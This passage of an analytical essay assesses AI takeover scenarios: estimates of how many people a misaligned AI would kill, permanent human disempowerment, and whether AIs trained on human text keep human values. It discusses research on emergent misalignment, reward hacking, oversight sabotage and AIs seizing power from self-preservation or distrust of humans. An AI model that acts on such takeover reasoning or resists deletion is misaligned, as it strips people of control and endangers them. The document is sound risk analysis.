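Soares doesn't expect trade to save people either. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them, but Soares says nobody knows how to build one.

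### How much it would cost to spare humans

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, replied in the comments that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people by accident, and he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. The energy in living things is negligible by comparison. He also thought that a very powerful AI could guard against human rebels using less than a trillionth of its resources.

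If sparing humans takes so few resources, an AI's very weak preference for or against their survival could decide whether they live. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more than that on the environment, on gods whose existence many people doubt, and on strangers they hardly care about. An AI with a similarly weak concern for people would let them live. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent rather than 99 per cent.

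Christiano still thought humanity could die in several ways, and he considered a war between AIs the most likely of these. Expanding a few days faster would gain almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them got most of the resources, so each might be unwilling to slow down for humans. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people because it had no other safe way to win. And an AI could have a particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to accept even a short delay.

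Soares answered that his post was only about what an utterly indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he didn't expect this to help the people who already exist. So they agree more than their main claims suggest. Soares's argument is strong if the AI has no concern for people, but by Christiano's figures, a little concern of the right kind would be enough to change the result.

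### An estimate of the death toll

In the Redwood Research notes of September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used similar considerations to estimate 50 per cent expected deaths and a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts some outcomes as death that other people might not. If an AI rewired someone's brain against their will until they were an extremely different person, he would count them as dead. He would also count someone as dead if an AI scanned their brain and copied it into a computer, unless they accepted the change on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover killing every human within 300 years.

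Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, the danger in Soares's argument. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, for example, or racing other AIs, or it might never get round to such a small priority. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and works. He then makes two small adjustments in humanity's favour, because some AIs might care much more about people and others might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills all of them.

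| Cause of death | How many people it might kill | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 per cent chance of a high fraction; about 30 per cent of people in expectation | 15 per cent |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something equivalent to them | 8 per cent chance of many deaths | 4 per cent |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25 per cent of people in expectation | 5 per cent |

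Greenblatt's chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 per cent, which he rounds up to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die from all causes. That adds roughly another 25 per cent, so the expected share of people who die is about half.

Deaths during the takeover itself are the hardest to estimate. One reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless. Another reader objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI would not. Greenblatt's better argument is that mass killing early on could provoke a strong response, while an AI that waited could gain power gradually. By the end it might be so far ahead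 that killing people would hardly improve its chances.

The result depends much more on the 85 per cent figure than on any of this. One sceptical reader of the notes would allow at most 15 per cent. With that figure and Greenblatt's unchanged 80 per cent, a small motivation would save people from industrial expansion in only 12 per cent of cases, and takeover would be nearly as deadly as extinction.

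### Whether slight caring would be enough

Greenblatt gives two reasons an AI that took over might spare people. It might care about them itself, perhaps because it was trained on human writing. Or someone else who cares about humans might reward it for sparing them.

In the simplest form of the trade argument, the AI expects to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or who would think better of an AI that had spared them. Other versions rely on acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. Christiano imagines a human civilisation that keeps control of its AI, runs simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and rewards the ones that treat their humans kindly. An AI that had really won might not be able to rule out being in such a simulation, and leaving people alive would be a precaution that used few of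 its resources.

Soares called one version of these arguments "mumbojumbo", although he accepted that aliens might plausibly buy stored copies of human brains. The sceptical reader thought that surviving civilisations would be too rare to offer much, and that aliens would have to be upset by the loss of humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere. Another reader noted that some buyers might pay for living people with a star system of their own, while others would prefer an unchanged copy in storage. If nobody ever runs the copy, storage is not much better than death for the person it came from.

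Soares's main objection to the first source is that an AI's weak preferences may not be about the people who exist now. He compares the AI to humans who set out to preserve nature but remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste, ending up with an improved imitation of nature. An AI that cared slightly about something like humans could likewise replace them with an imitation that suited it better, and Soares counts that as killing them.

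Greenblatt answers that caring about people can mean respecting what they want. If humans met aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet, he doubts that humans would kill them for the materials, and he thinks an AI could plausibly acquire the same attitude. Someone who respects others in this way doesn't look for the best possible arrangement of their atoms. One reader objected that very few of the minds an AI might have would care about people in this way. Greenblatt replied that humans do so to some degree, and that commercial training might be enough for AIs to do so as well. Neither side has much evidence.

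Another objection is that even a billionth of the galaxies within reach is a huge amount for an AI to give up for one planet. There are about four billion such galaxies, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what would happen to the survivors of a takeover. A billionth of them is about four galaxies, or some 400 billion stars if each has as many as our own. In the Redwood discussion, a reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that valued humans slightly might likewise use all the galaxies for things it valued more.

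Greenblatt accepted that some preferences work like this, but said he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share was in absolute terms. He suggested that even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The disagreement is therefore about the structure of an AI's goals as well as their content. An AI that always chose the largest total value across the universe would behave like the shopper, even if it cared slightly about people. An AI that also cared slightly, but had something like a sense of what it may not do to others, would spare people when that took only a small share of its resources.

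### Permanent disempowerment

If people do survive, they would probably live in what writers on AI risk call permanent disempowerment. Humanity continues, perhaps comfortably, but an AI decides what happens to nearly everything and never gives back control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of building advanced AI soon. The argument depends on the AI caring at least slightly about human welfare, just as people would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources.

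The essay is fairly optimistic about how well the survivors would live. People treat farm animals badly because they want cheap meat, and conquerors have mistreated the conquered because they wanted labour or land. An advanced AI would have no use for human work, so it would have no similar reason to keep people in poor conditions. Its technology would also let it provide a great deal for them with whatever resources it set aside.

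The survivors would still lose a great deal. They would lack the matter and energy to grow into minds as powerful as the AI's. After the stars burned out, a civilisation with a tiny share of resources would have to shrink or end much sooner than one with galaxies in reserve. The survivors would also depend entirely on the AI's goodwill. One commenter thought this arrangement fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would give them some real power.

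Another commenter cited an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If an AI enclosed the Sun, leaving enough sunlight for the Earth would mean giving up about the same share of its resources as a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars. Yet billionaires don't give every stranger a couple of dollars. The essay's defenders replied that a billionaire faces millions of possible claims, whereas humanity is a single, very conspicuous one. People do spend money to save endangered species, but they have also driven species to extinction, many of which would have been inexpensive to save.

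### Animals and the rest of the biosphere

Human extinction need not harm other species, and many would benefit. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists habitat destruction, pollution and overexploitation among the causes of current species loss, and all three would largely stop if people vanished. Animals that depend on humans, such as most livestock, would fare badly at first. In the longer run, forests and fish populations would recover, and another intelligent species might evolve.

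How much other life survived would depend on the cause. A pathogen that infected only humans would leave almost all other species alive. An asteroid the size of the one that struck 66 million years ago would destroy much more, since each of the five great mass extinctions, including the one at that time, eliminated more than 75 per cent of species. A nuclear winter would kill more species than the pathogen but fewer than the asteroid. Mirror bacteria could be worse for wildlife than most other threats, because they might infect plants and animals as well as people.

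Takeover is more dangerous for other species because an AI might use the planet itself. If it boiled the oceans with waste heat, took the Earth apart for materials or blocked the sunlight, nothing would be left to recover. Greenblatt estimates that storing or running copies of human minds would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in their bodies would take more, and preserving the Earth more still, although he thinks even that would take less than a billionth. An AI with only a slight concern for people might therefore move them into shelters and destroy the biosphere around them.

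An AI takeover that spared people but destroyed wildlife would be the reverse of a pandemic that killed only humans. Anyone who values species and ecosystems for their own sake has a strong reason to think the takeover worse. This is less clear for someone who cares only about the welfare of individual animals. By that standard, the end of wild nature would not be a loss on balance if most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, as some people believe. An AI that left the Earth alone and expanded elsewhere would do little harm to other species.

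### Ranking the outcomes for people now alive

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view has reason to count the loss to people alive when the catastrophe happens, but not the billions of people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

Let the rest of an ordinary life be worth 1 to the person living it. Extinction then costs each person 1. Suppose a takeover kills a fraction *d* of people, and the rest of a survivor's life is worth *w* on average. The average loss per person is

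1 − (1 − *d*) × *w*

With Greenblatt's figure of one half for *d*, and survivors who live as well as they would have otherwise, the loss is 0.5, so takeover is half as bad as extinction. If 90 per cent of people die and the rest live half as well as before, the loss is 0.95. Takeover is less bad than extinction as long as *w* is above 0 and anyone survives. If everyone dies, the two are equally bad.

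If the AI's medicine gave survivors very long and good lives, *w* could be above 2, and a takeover that killed half of humanity would leave people better off on average than no takeover would. Most people would reject that conclusion, since it ignores the rights of those who died and the survivors' loss of self-government. Survival can also be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat against someone else. If survivors had a 98 per cent chance of lives worth 1 and a 2 per cent chance of lives worth −100, *w* would be −1.02, and takeover would be worse than extinction even if nobody died in it. People who fear such outcomes can prefer takeover on this ground only if they think the outcomes are very unlikely or not much worse than death.

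### Ranking the outcomes for the human species

Some philosophers think the end of humanity would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Samuel Scheffler imagines a world in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He argues that many people would lose confidence in the value of what they do, because research, art and political causes get much of their point from the people who will carry them on. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives people a reason to preserve it that doesn't depend on a duty to create as many happy people as possible.

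On views like these, a takeover with survivors is usually much better than extinction, because humanity goes on. Greenblatt's estimates imply about a 75 per cent chance that humanity would survive the first 300 years after a takeover. The number of survivors matters far less than it does on the person-affecting view, provided there are enough to continue the species. A population in a reserve might keep its languages, families and religions, though it is less clear that Scheffler's researchers would see much point in their work if an AI had already done it. Someone who thinks humanity is valuable partly because it makes its own history would consider much of that value lost.

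The two kinds of view lead to different judgments if an AI kills everyone and later brings humanity back. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that a stingy AI could let everyone die and recreate the species from stored genetic data, with AIs posing as the first human society and internet archives supplying the culture. This would be as bad as extinction for the people alive at the time, but for someone who values only the continuation of the species, it may be hardly worse than if those people had survived.

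If an AI kills everyone and never brings humans back, a view that values only the human species implies that takeover is as bad as extinction, whatever the AI goes on to build. Critics call this view speciesist because it rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be worth as much as a human one. It could also justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century, causing billions of early deaths, if the delay made extinction slightly less likely. Its defenders can reply that people may care especially about humanity, as they do about their own families, without denying that others matter. But if others matter too, the defenders still have to ask whether an AI's successors would have lives worth living.

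## Would an AI trained on human data keep any human values?

How a misaligned AI would use the space it took depends on its goals. People who put *m*, the value it would create per unit of resources, close to 0 usually picture goals with no connection to human life, such as making paperclips. People who expect a higher figure point out that companies train today's AI systems on human writing, and they think the systems may pick up some human values from it.

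### How training could give an AI goals

Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until it gets good at predicting what comes next in a huge quantity of text. To predict a quarrel on a web forum or the next page of a novel, a model needs some grasp of what the people involved believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, compares a pretrained model to an author who has to understand every character's psychology.

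Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Developers don't write a goal into the model during training. If reinforcement learning rewards code that passes its tests, the model might come to care about good software, about pleasing whoever asked, or only about passing tests. A model would score about the same in training with any of these motives, but they could lead to very different behaviour in an AI with more freedom.

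An AI could also understand a value without being moved by it. A successful fraudster understands honesty because he has to know what honest people expect. In pretraining, an AI learns to predict the writing of both kind and cruel people, so it learns the concepts of human vice along with those of human morality. The disagreement over *m* is largely about which of these concepts, if any, would become the AI's own motives.

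### Barnett's argument that AI goals would resemble human ones

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, made the optimistic case in 2024. He assumes that developers will pretrain future AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having. He expects those ideas to play a large part in shaping what the AIs want, so their preferences would resemble the ones implicit in human writing but not match them exactly.

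Barnett adds that an AI whose alignment failed would have had much the same pretraining as one whose alignment succeeded, so he sees little reason to expect the misaligned one to be far more alien. He accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but he doubts that the AIs people actually build will want anything as perverse as maximizing the number of paperclips.

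He also thinks humans set a lower standard than people assume. He cites 2019 figures showing that the median American household devoted 3.1 per cent of its spending to gifts and charity, and he expects people with obedient AIs to use them mostly to enrich themselves. Few people are total utilitarians, and many want to keep wilderness untouched even if it could hold data centres full of happy minds. By a utilitarian standard, then, an AI with roughly human moral concepts might do about as well as humans, or better. This part of the case also depends on such AIs being conscious, which is far from settled.

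The assumption about data is reasonable for current models but could fail later. Neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human games, so any goal-directedness they have did not come from human writing. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunities to develop goals in the same way, especially if developers trained them to do things no human does, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. They also see an opposing influence in pretraining data, which now includes text about earlier AI assistants and so gives new models a ready-made idea of what an AI assistant is like.

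The claim that an AI with human concepts would also have human-like preferences is harder to defend. Paul Christiano has objected to comparing AIs to children. He thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximising profit in its own strange way. A corporation consists of people and works entirely within human culture, yet it pursues something much narrower than what any of its employees cares about. Reinforcement learning that rewards commercially useful work could narrow an AI's goals in a similar way.

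Nate Soares went further in 2022, arguing that a randomly chosen alien species would probably share more with humans than an AI built by methods like today's would, because the alien would also have evolved. Human concern for strangers, he suggests, came from an unusual combination of conditions. People's success depended on more than their close relatives, they couldn't calculate exactly which kindnesses would benefit them, and natural selection didn't have time to remove the kindness that didn't. Some aliens will have evolved under similar conditions. An AI gets its drives from training that rewards it for doing well at tasks its makers chose, and Soares expects the by-products of that process to overlap much less with human values. He guesses that a future guided by a random alien species would be less valuable than one guided by human values by a large factor, and that one guided by a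 misaligned AI would be less valuable still by another large factor. He also warns that he is generalising from one evolved species and could easily be wrong.

Barnett and Soares are comparing different kinds of resemblance to humans. The alien acquired its goals in much the same way humans did, while the AI has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about human goals. If motives come mainly from the process that produces a mind, Soares is right to rank the alien higher. If learning to imitate people also transmits their motives, training on several trillion words of human text makes the AI resemble us in a way the alien doesn't. But an anthropologist can describe a tribe's customs without adopting them, so training on human text isn't enough to settle whether an AI would share human motives.

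Even if Barnett is right, the outcome may not be good. Soares points out that an alien with more human-like goals is more likely to care about the same things people do, including being cruel to people. The same applies to an AI, and one that picked up human sadism and vengefulness could push *m* below 0.

### Do language models have preferences?

If AIs inherit motives from human text, present models might already show signs of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such signs in 23 language models. They drew up 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, recorded how often the model chose each option, and then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices. Their formula gives every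 outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s, and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

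The predictions were better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Larger models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining data overlaps, as one would expect from Barnett's argument.

The preferences themselves were less reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would defend either judgment, although both presumably come from human data somehow. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force and to having their values changed.

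Several later papers dispute that these choices amount to values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two things were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. Between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers about stated preferences were then neutral, depending on the model, so a test that accepts only "A" or "B" can make indifference look like a ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) raised a related worry that the results of surveys of models' cultural values can depend on how researchers design the test.

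Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether AI models still prefer an outcome when it is improved. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and had an AI write three progressively worse and three progressively better versions of each. They then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times. A model that values something ought to choose it at least as often when it gets better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in 41.3 per cent of the comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 54.1 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, the figures rose to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, but the smaller model did better both times, which is some evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

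The most important challenge to using these rankings to predict what an AI would do comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Zhou and Ackerman reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the same models tasks such as writing essays, grant abstracts and translations, and told them that if their piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

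Another result in the same experiment suggests that some values affect behaviour. When success would fund something plainly harmful, models produced worse work than when the prompt mentioned no cause, winning only 40.5 per cent of the comparisons. Developers train their models heavily against helping with harm, and this training seems to have affected the models' behaviour, while the ranking of nationalities had not.

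### When narrow training spreads

Some of the clearest evidence about how training shapes an AI's character comes from experiments by Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic ways when asked general questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the researchers used secure code, or the same kind of insecure code framed as teaching material.

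Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in other areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on bad advice they had generated about one subject at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Whichever of these subjects they used, the model also gave bad answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong information about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples. The team thinks this suggests that the model already contained something like a bad character, which training only had to bring out.

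They then analysed GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour of the altered models.

The effect is also fragile. Wang and colleagues removed it completely from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training six models on risky or harmful advice, with ordinary conversations making up half the data. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks in which it learned to cheat the scoring, they found more deception and more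 sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment. This milder result is probably more relevant, because cheating on real tasks is closer to what might go wrong at an AI company than training on deliberately bad advice.

### Models as actors

Marks and colleagues explain these findings with the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters from the text it has seen, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model on a particular answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

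When the user asks for insecure code, writing it is not evidence of bad character, and training on the same code no longer causes broad misalignment. The account predicts this, and the result is hard to explain without it. Interpretability research also supports the account, since models seem to represent the Assistant with the same internal features they use for people and fictional characters in their pretraining data. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones.

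If this account is complete, a misaligned AI would probably have recognisable faults, such as the ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment that Marks and colleagues list. Its goals would fall within the human range, as Barnett expects, but towards the nasty end. It might build something like an empire, with subjects and monuments, which could contain worthwhile lives or a great deal of misery.

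Human writing also includes stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, so it most likely came from the many stories in which an AI wants to make paperclips. An AI could in principle become a paperclip maximiser by learning from people who worried about that outcome. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

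The Assistant's character may not fully explain the model's behavior. At one extreme, the underlying model might be like a physics engine that runs the Assistant without having aims of its own. At the other, it might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve an end that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

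An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The researchers gave it an unfinished user message about a coin toss that would decide whether it did a task it liked or one it strongly disliked. In one case, it completed the message with the result that led to the task it liked 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. The pretrained version had no such bias. So the preferences created by post-training affected text written in the user's voice, although Marks and colleagues don't think this settles much.

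### From today's models to an AI that could take over

These experiments show that human text shapes the behaviour of today's models, including their bad behaviour. This makes purely random goals less likely than they seemed when people imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine by hand. The experiments also show that fairly small changes in training can greatly change a model's character, for better or worse.

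Results from current models are much weaker evidence about an AI able to seize the world. Developers would have trained such an AI far more heavily on long, difficult tasks, and it might help design its own successors. It might understand why researchers were questioning it and answer accordingly. It would also have options that no current model has. Suppose an AI has learned to value human approval. In a chat window, it gets approval by being helpful. If it controlled a solar system, it might get more by manufacturing billions of simple creatures that approve of everything. Its motive would be the same in both cases, and no test in a chat window would have distinguished that motive from kindness.

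### What a takeover reveals about the AI

Another reason not to judge a conquering AI by today's assistants is that the value *m* applies only to misaligned AIs that took control, and these are unlikely to be typical of the AIs people might have built.

Suppose that 90 per cent of possible advanced AIs would have broadly humane values, and that a humane AI would seize power 1 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent of the time. Humane AIs would then take over in 0.9 per cent of all cases and the others in 3 per cent, so only 23 per cent of takeovers would involve a humane AI. If a future controlled by a humane AI is worth 0.5 and one controlled by any other AI is worth nothing, the average value would be 0.45 across all possible AIs but about 0.12 across those that take over.

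The size of this effect depends on how much the two kinds of AI differ in their willingness to take control. If takeover were so easy and tempting that humane AIs did it 20 per cent of the time, 86 per cent of takeovers would be by humane AIs, which is hardly a change. A takeover is also stronger evidence about an AI's respect for human authority than about its plans for distant galaxies. An AI might take power because it believes humans are about to ruin the future, or because it expects them to delete it, and then use that power quite decently. But most people who have tried to seize power with good intentions have not behaved well afterwards, and the same might be true of AIs with human-like characters.

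*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a set of rough notes from 2025 by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, compares a takeover by AI with one by a person using AI. Davidson expects that a human-level AI would live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person, because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and because developers choose which behaviour to reward, while evolution and daily life have often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. He accepts that a takeover would be evidence against the AI, since it would mean that attempts to align it had failed badly, but the sort of person who would seize the world is probably also worse than average.

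The evidence probably counts more heavily against the AI than against a human. Ambition and ruthlessness are common among people, and many tyrants have loved their children or admired good music. But if an AI took over after developers had trained it throughout to be honest and accept correction, the patient, selfless character it showed in chat was never a reliable guide to what it wanted. That is a reason to give less weight to the observation that Davidson's comparison starts from. It also makes goals outside the human range more probable, though it doesn't show that the AI's goals would be worthless.

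### How much value partial overlap would keep

Even if an AI that took over shared many human values, the future might still be nearly worthless if the AI lacked an essential one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it, identically, until the end of time. Another mind might want people to have the right feelings but not care whether those feelings are about anything real. Yudkowsky claims that any one of several such omissions would destroy almost all the value of the future.

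Soares gives a similar reason for thinking that a random alien species would do much worse than humans. He says he wants a future full of strange minds, not one that conforms to present-day human tastes. But he thinks a taste for diversity and fairness towards all sentient beings is itself a complicated value, and he sees no reason for other minds to arrive at it by default.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world in which people care about several features that compete for limited resources, and an AI pursues an objective that omits at least one of them. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimising this objective as far as possible drives the omitted features to their lowest possible level. This happens even if the AI doesn't dislike those features, because it can use their resources elsewhere.

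Suppose, for example, that people care about comfort, friendship, variety and freedom, and that there are 100 units of resources. At first, each of the four gets 10 units and 60 are unused. The AI cares about the first three and ignores freedom. The table shows the result under two assumptions about how the four combine. Under the first, total value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Under the second, it is the fourth root of their product, so total value is zero if any one of them is missing.

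| Stage | Units for comfort, friendship, variety, freedom | Value as a sum | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 12.6 | 10 |
| AI has used the spare resources | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| AI has also taken freedom's share | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Best possible | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20 | 25 |

Whether value is a sum or a product, it rises at first because the AI puts idle resources to good use. Someone watching only the early stages would conclude that the AI's values were fine. Because those values partly overlap with human ones, the AI's world ends up with 87 per cent of the best possible value if value is a sum, but it ends up with none if value is a product. The theorem shows that omitted features will suffer, but how much value is lost depends on whether the remaining goods can make up for the missing one.

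Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive partly because they involve goods that nothing else seems to replace. A universe that only repeats a single happy experience does seem to have lost nearly everything of value. Other omissions seem less drastic. A civilisation with love, knowledge and play but no music would be poorer for it, though most people wouldn't call it worthless.

The Forethought essay *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, by MacAskill and finm, extends the argument to small errors. A future could go wrong in its treatment of digital minds, its population size, the kinds of lives people lead and many other respects. If its value is roughly the product of how well it does on each, a civilisation that got ten such things 80 per cent right would achieve only about 11 per cent of the possible value. MacAskill and finm also argue that if value grows in proportion to resources, the best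 uses of a galaxy may be vastly better than typical good ones, so a civilisation would need to aim precisely at the best uses to achieve most of what is possible.

Humans would probably miss such a narrow target too, but a human-led future has the advantage that billions of people with different blind spots can argue and trade, and one person may care about what another neglects. If an AI took over as many copies of a single mind, every copy would neglect the same things. Even if its values were typical of the human range, a universe controlled by one typical person is a worse prospect than one that many people share. Less would be lost if several quite different AIs took over and bargained with one another.

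The main reply to the fragility argument comes from people who think value has diminishing returns, so that a few galaxies full of flourishing people might be nearly as good as billions of such galaxies. An AI might give four of its roughly four billion galaxies to good lives, perhaps out of the same slight concern that might lead it to spare people already alive. If value is proportional to resources, this achieves a billionth of the possible value. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies plus one, it achieves about 7 per cent. If *n* galaxies are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so that value can never exceed 1, it achieves 80 per cent. Many people's intuitions, at least outside philosophy, are closer to the 80 per cent than to the billionth.

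MacAskill and finm answer that few views of this kind make a good future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains many good civilisations far away, the good that people or AIs do here is a small addition to a large total. Over so small an addition, value grows almost in proportion to resources, so four galaxies again count for about a billionth of what could have been added. The reply works only if the limit applies just to value that comes from Earth. People who think happiness has diminishing returns also don't usually think the same of torture, and they may not accept that happiness can cancel it out. On that view, four galaxies of good lives would do little to make up for an AI that ran even a small part of its economy on suffering minds.

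## Would a civilisation of AI successors be valuable in itself?

An AI with goals that no human shares could still create something valuable. Suppose it wanted only paperclips but enjoyed making them. A galaxy full of such AIs would contain a great deal of happiness, and they would be moral patients whose lives went well. An AI that felt nothing could also create value if its plans involved filling planets with creatures who lived wonderful lives. Both kinds of value would raise *m*, the value that a misaligned AI creates per unit of resources.

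In 2018, Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI can have a good or bad life from whether it wants good things. He argued that the long-run future depends mostly on what the AI wants, because that determines what happens to everything else. He worried that compassionate people would confuse the two questions and treat arguments for being kind to AIs as arguments for being happy with whatever AIs choose to do. Someone can think AIs deserve kind treatment without wanting them to be in power.

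### Christiano's question about good successors

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This test is demanding because, if a good human-led future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the AI's future must be worth about 0.9. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value that people lose by failing to align AI, but said that more thought could move the figure down to 0 or above 90 per cent. His estimate is for unaligned AIs in general and doesn't account for what seizing power would reveal about an AI.

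Christiano offered a simulated civilisation as a counterexample to the view, which he often met among people who work on alignment, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. In his example, people simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than our own. They then show its members the real world and hand over control. The new rulers would live in computers, so ecological disasters would hardly threaten them, and they would perhaps think a thousand times faster than we do, so they could more easily keep up with any AIs they built. Nobody would have designed them to want what humans want, but they would have come about in much the same way as humans did. He doubted that the value of a civilisation depends on details such as whether its planet is 10 per cent smaller.

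The simpler of Christiano's two reasons for being generous to such beings is the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country harming another. Humans got here first and so have all the power over any AI they might create. A good cosmic citizen might prefer handing over control to an utterly alien AI to insisting on human control and running a large risk of extinction. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, but he accepted that real AIs almost certainly won't.

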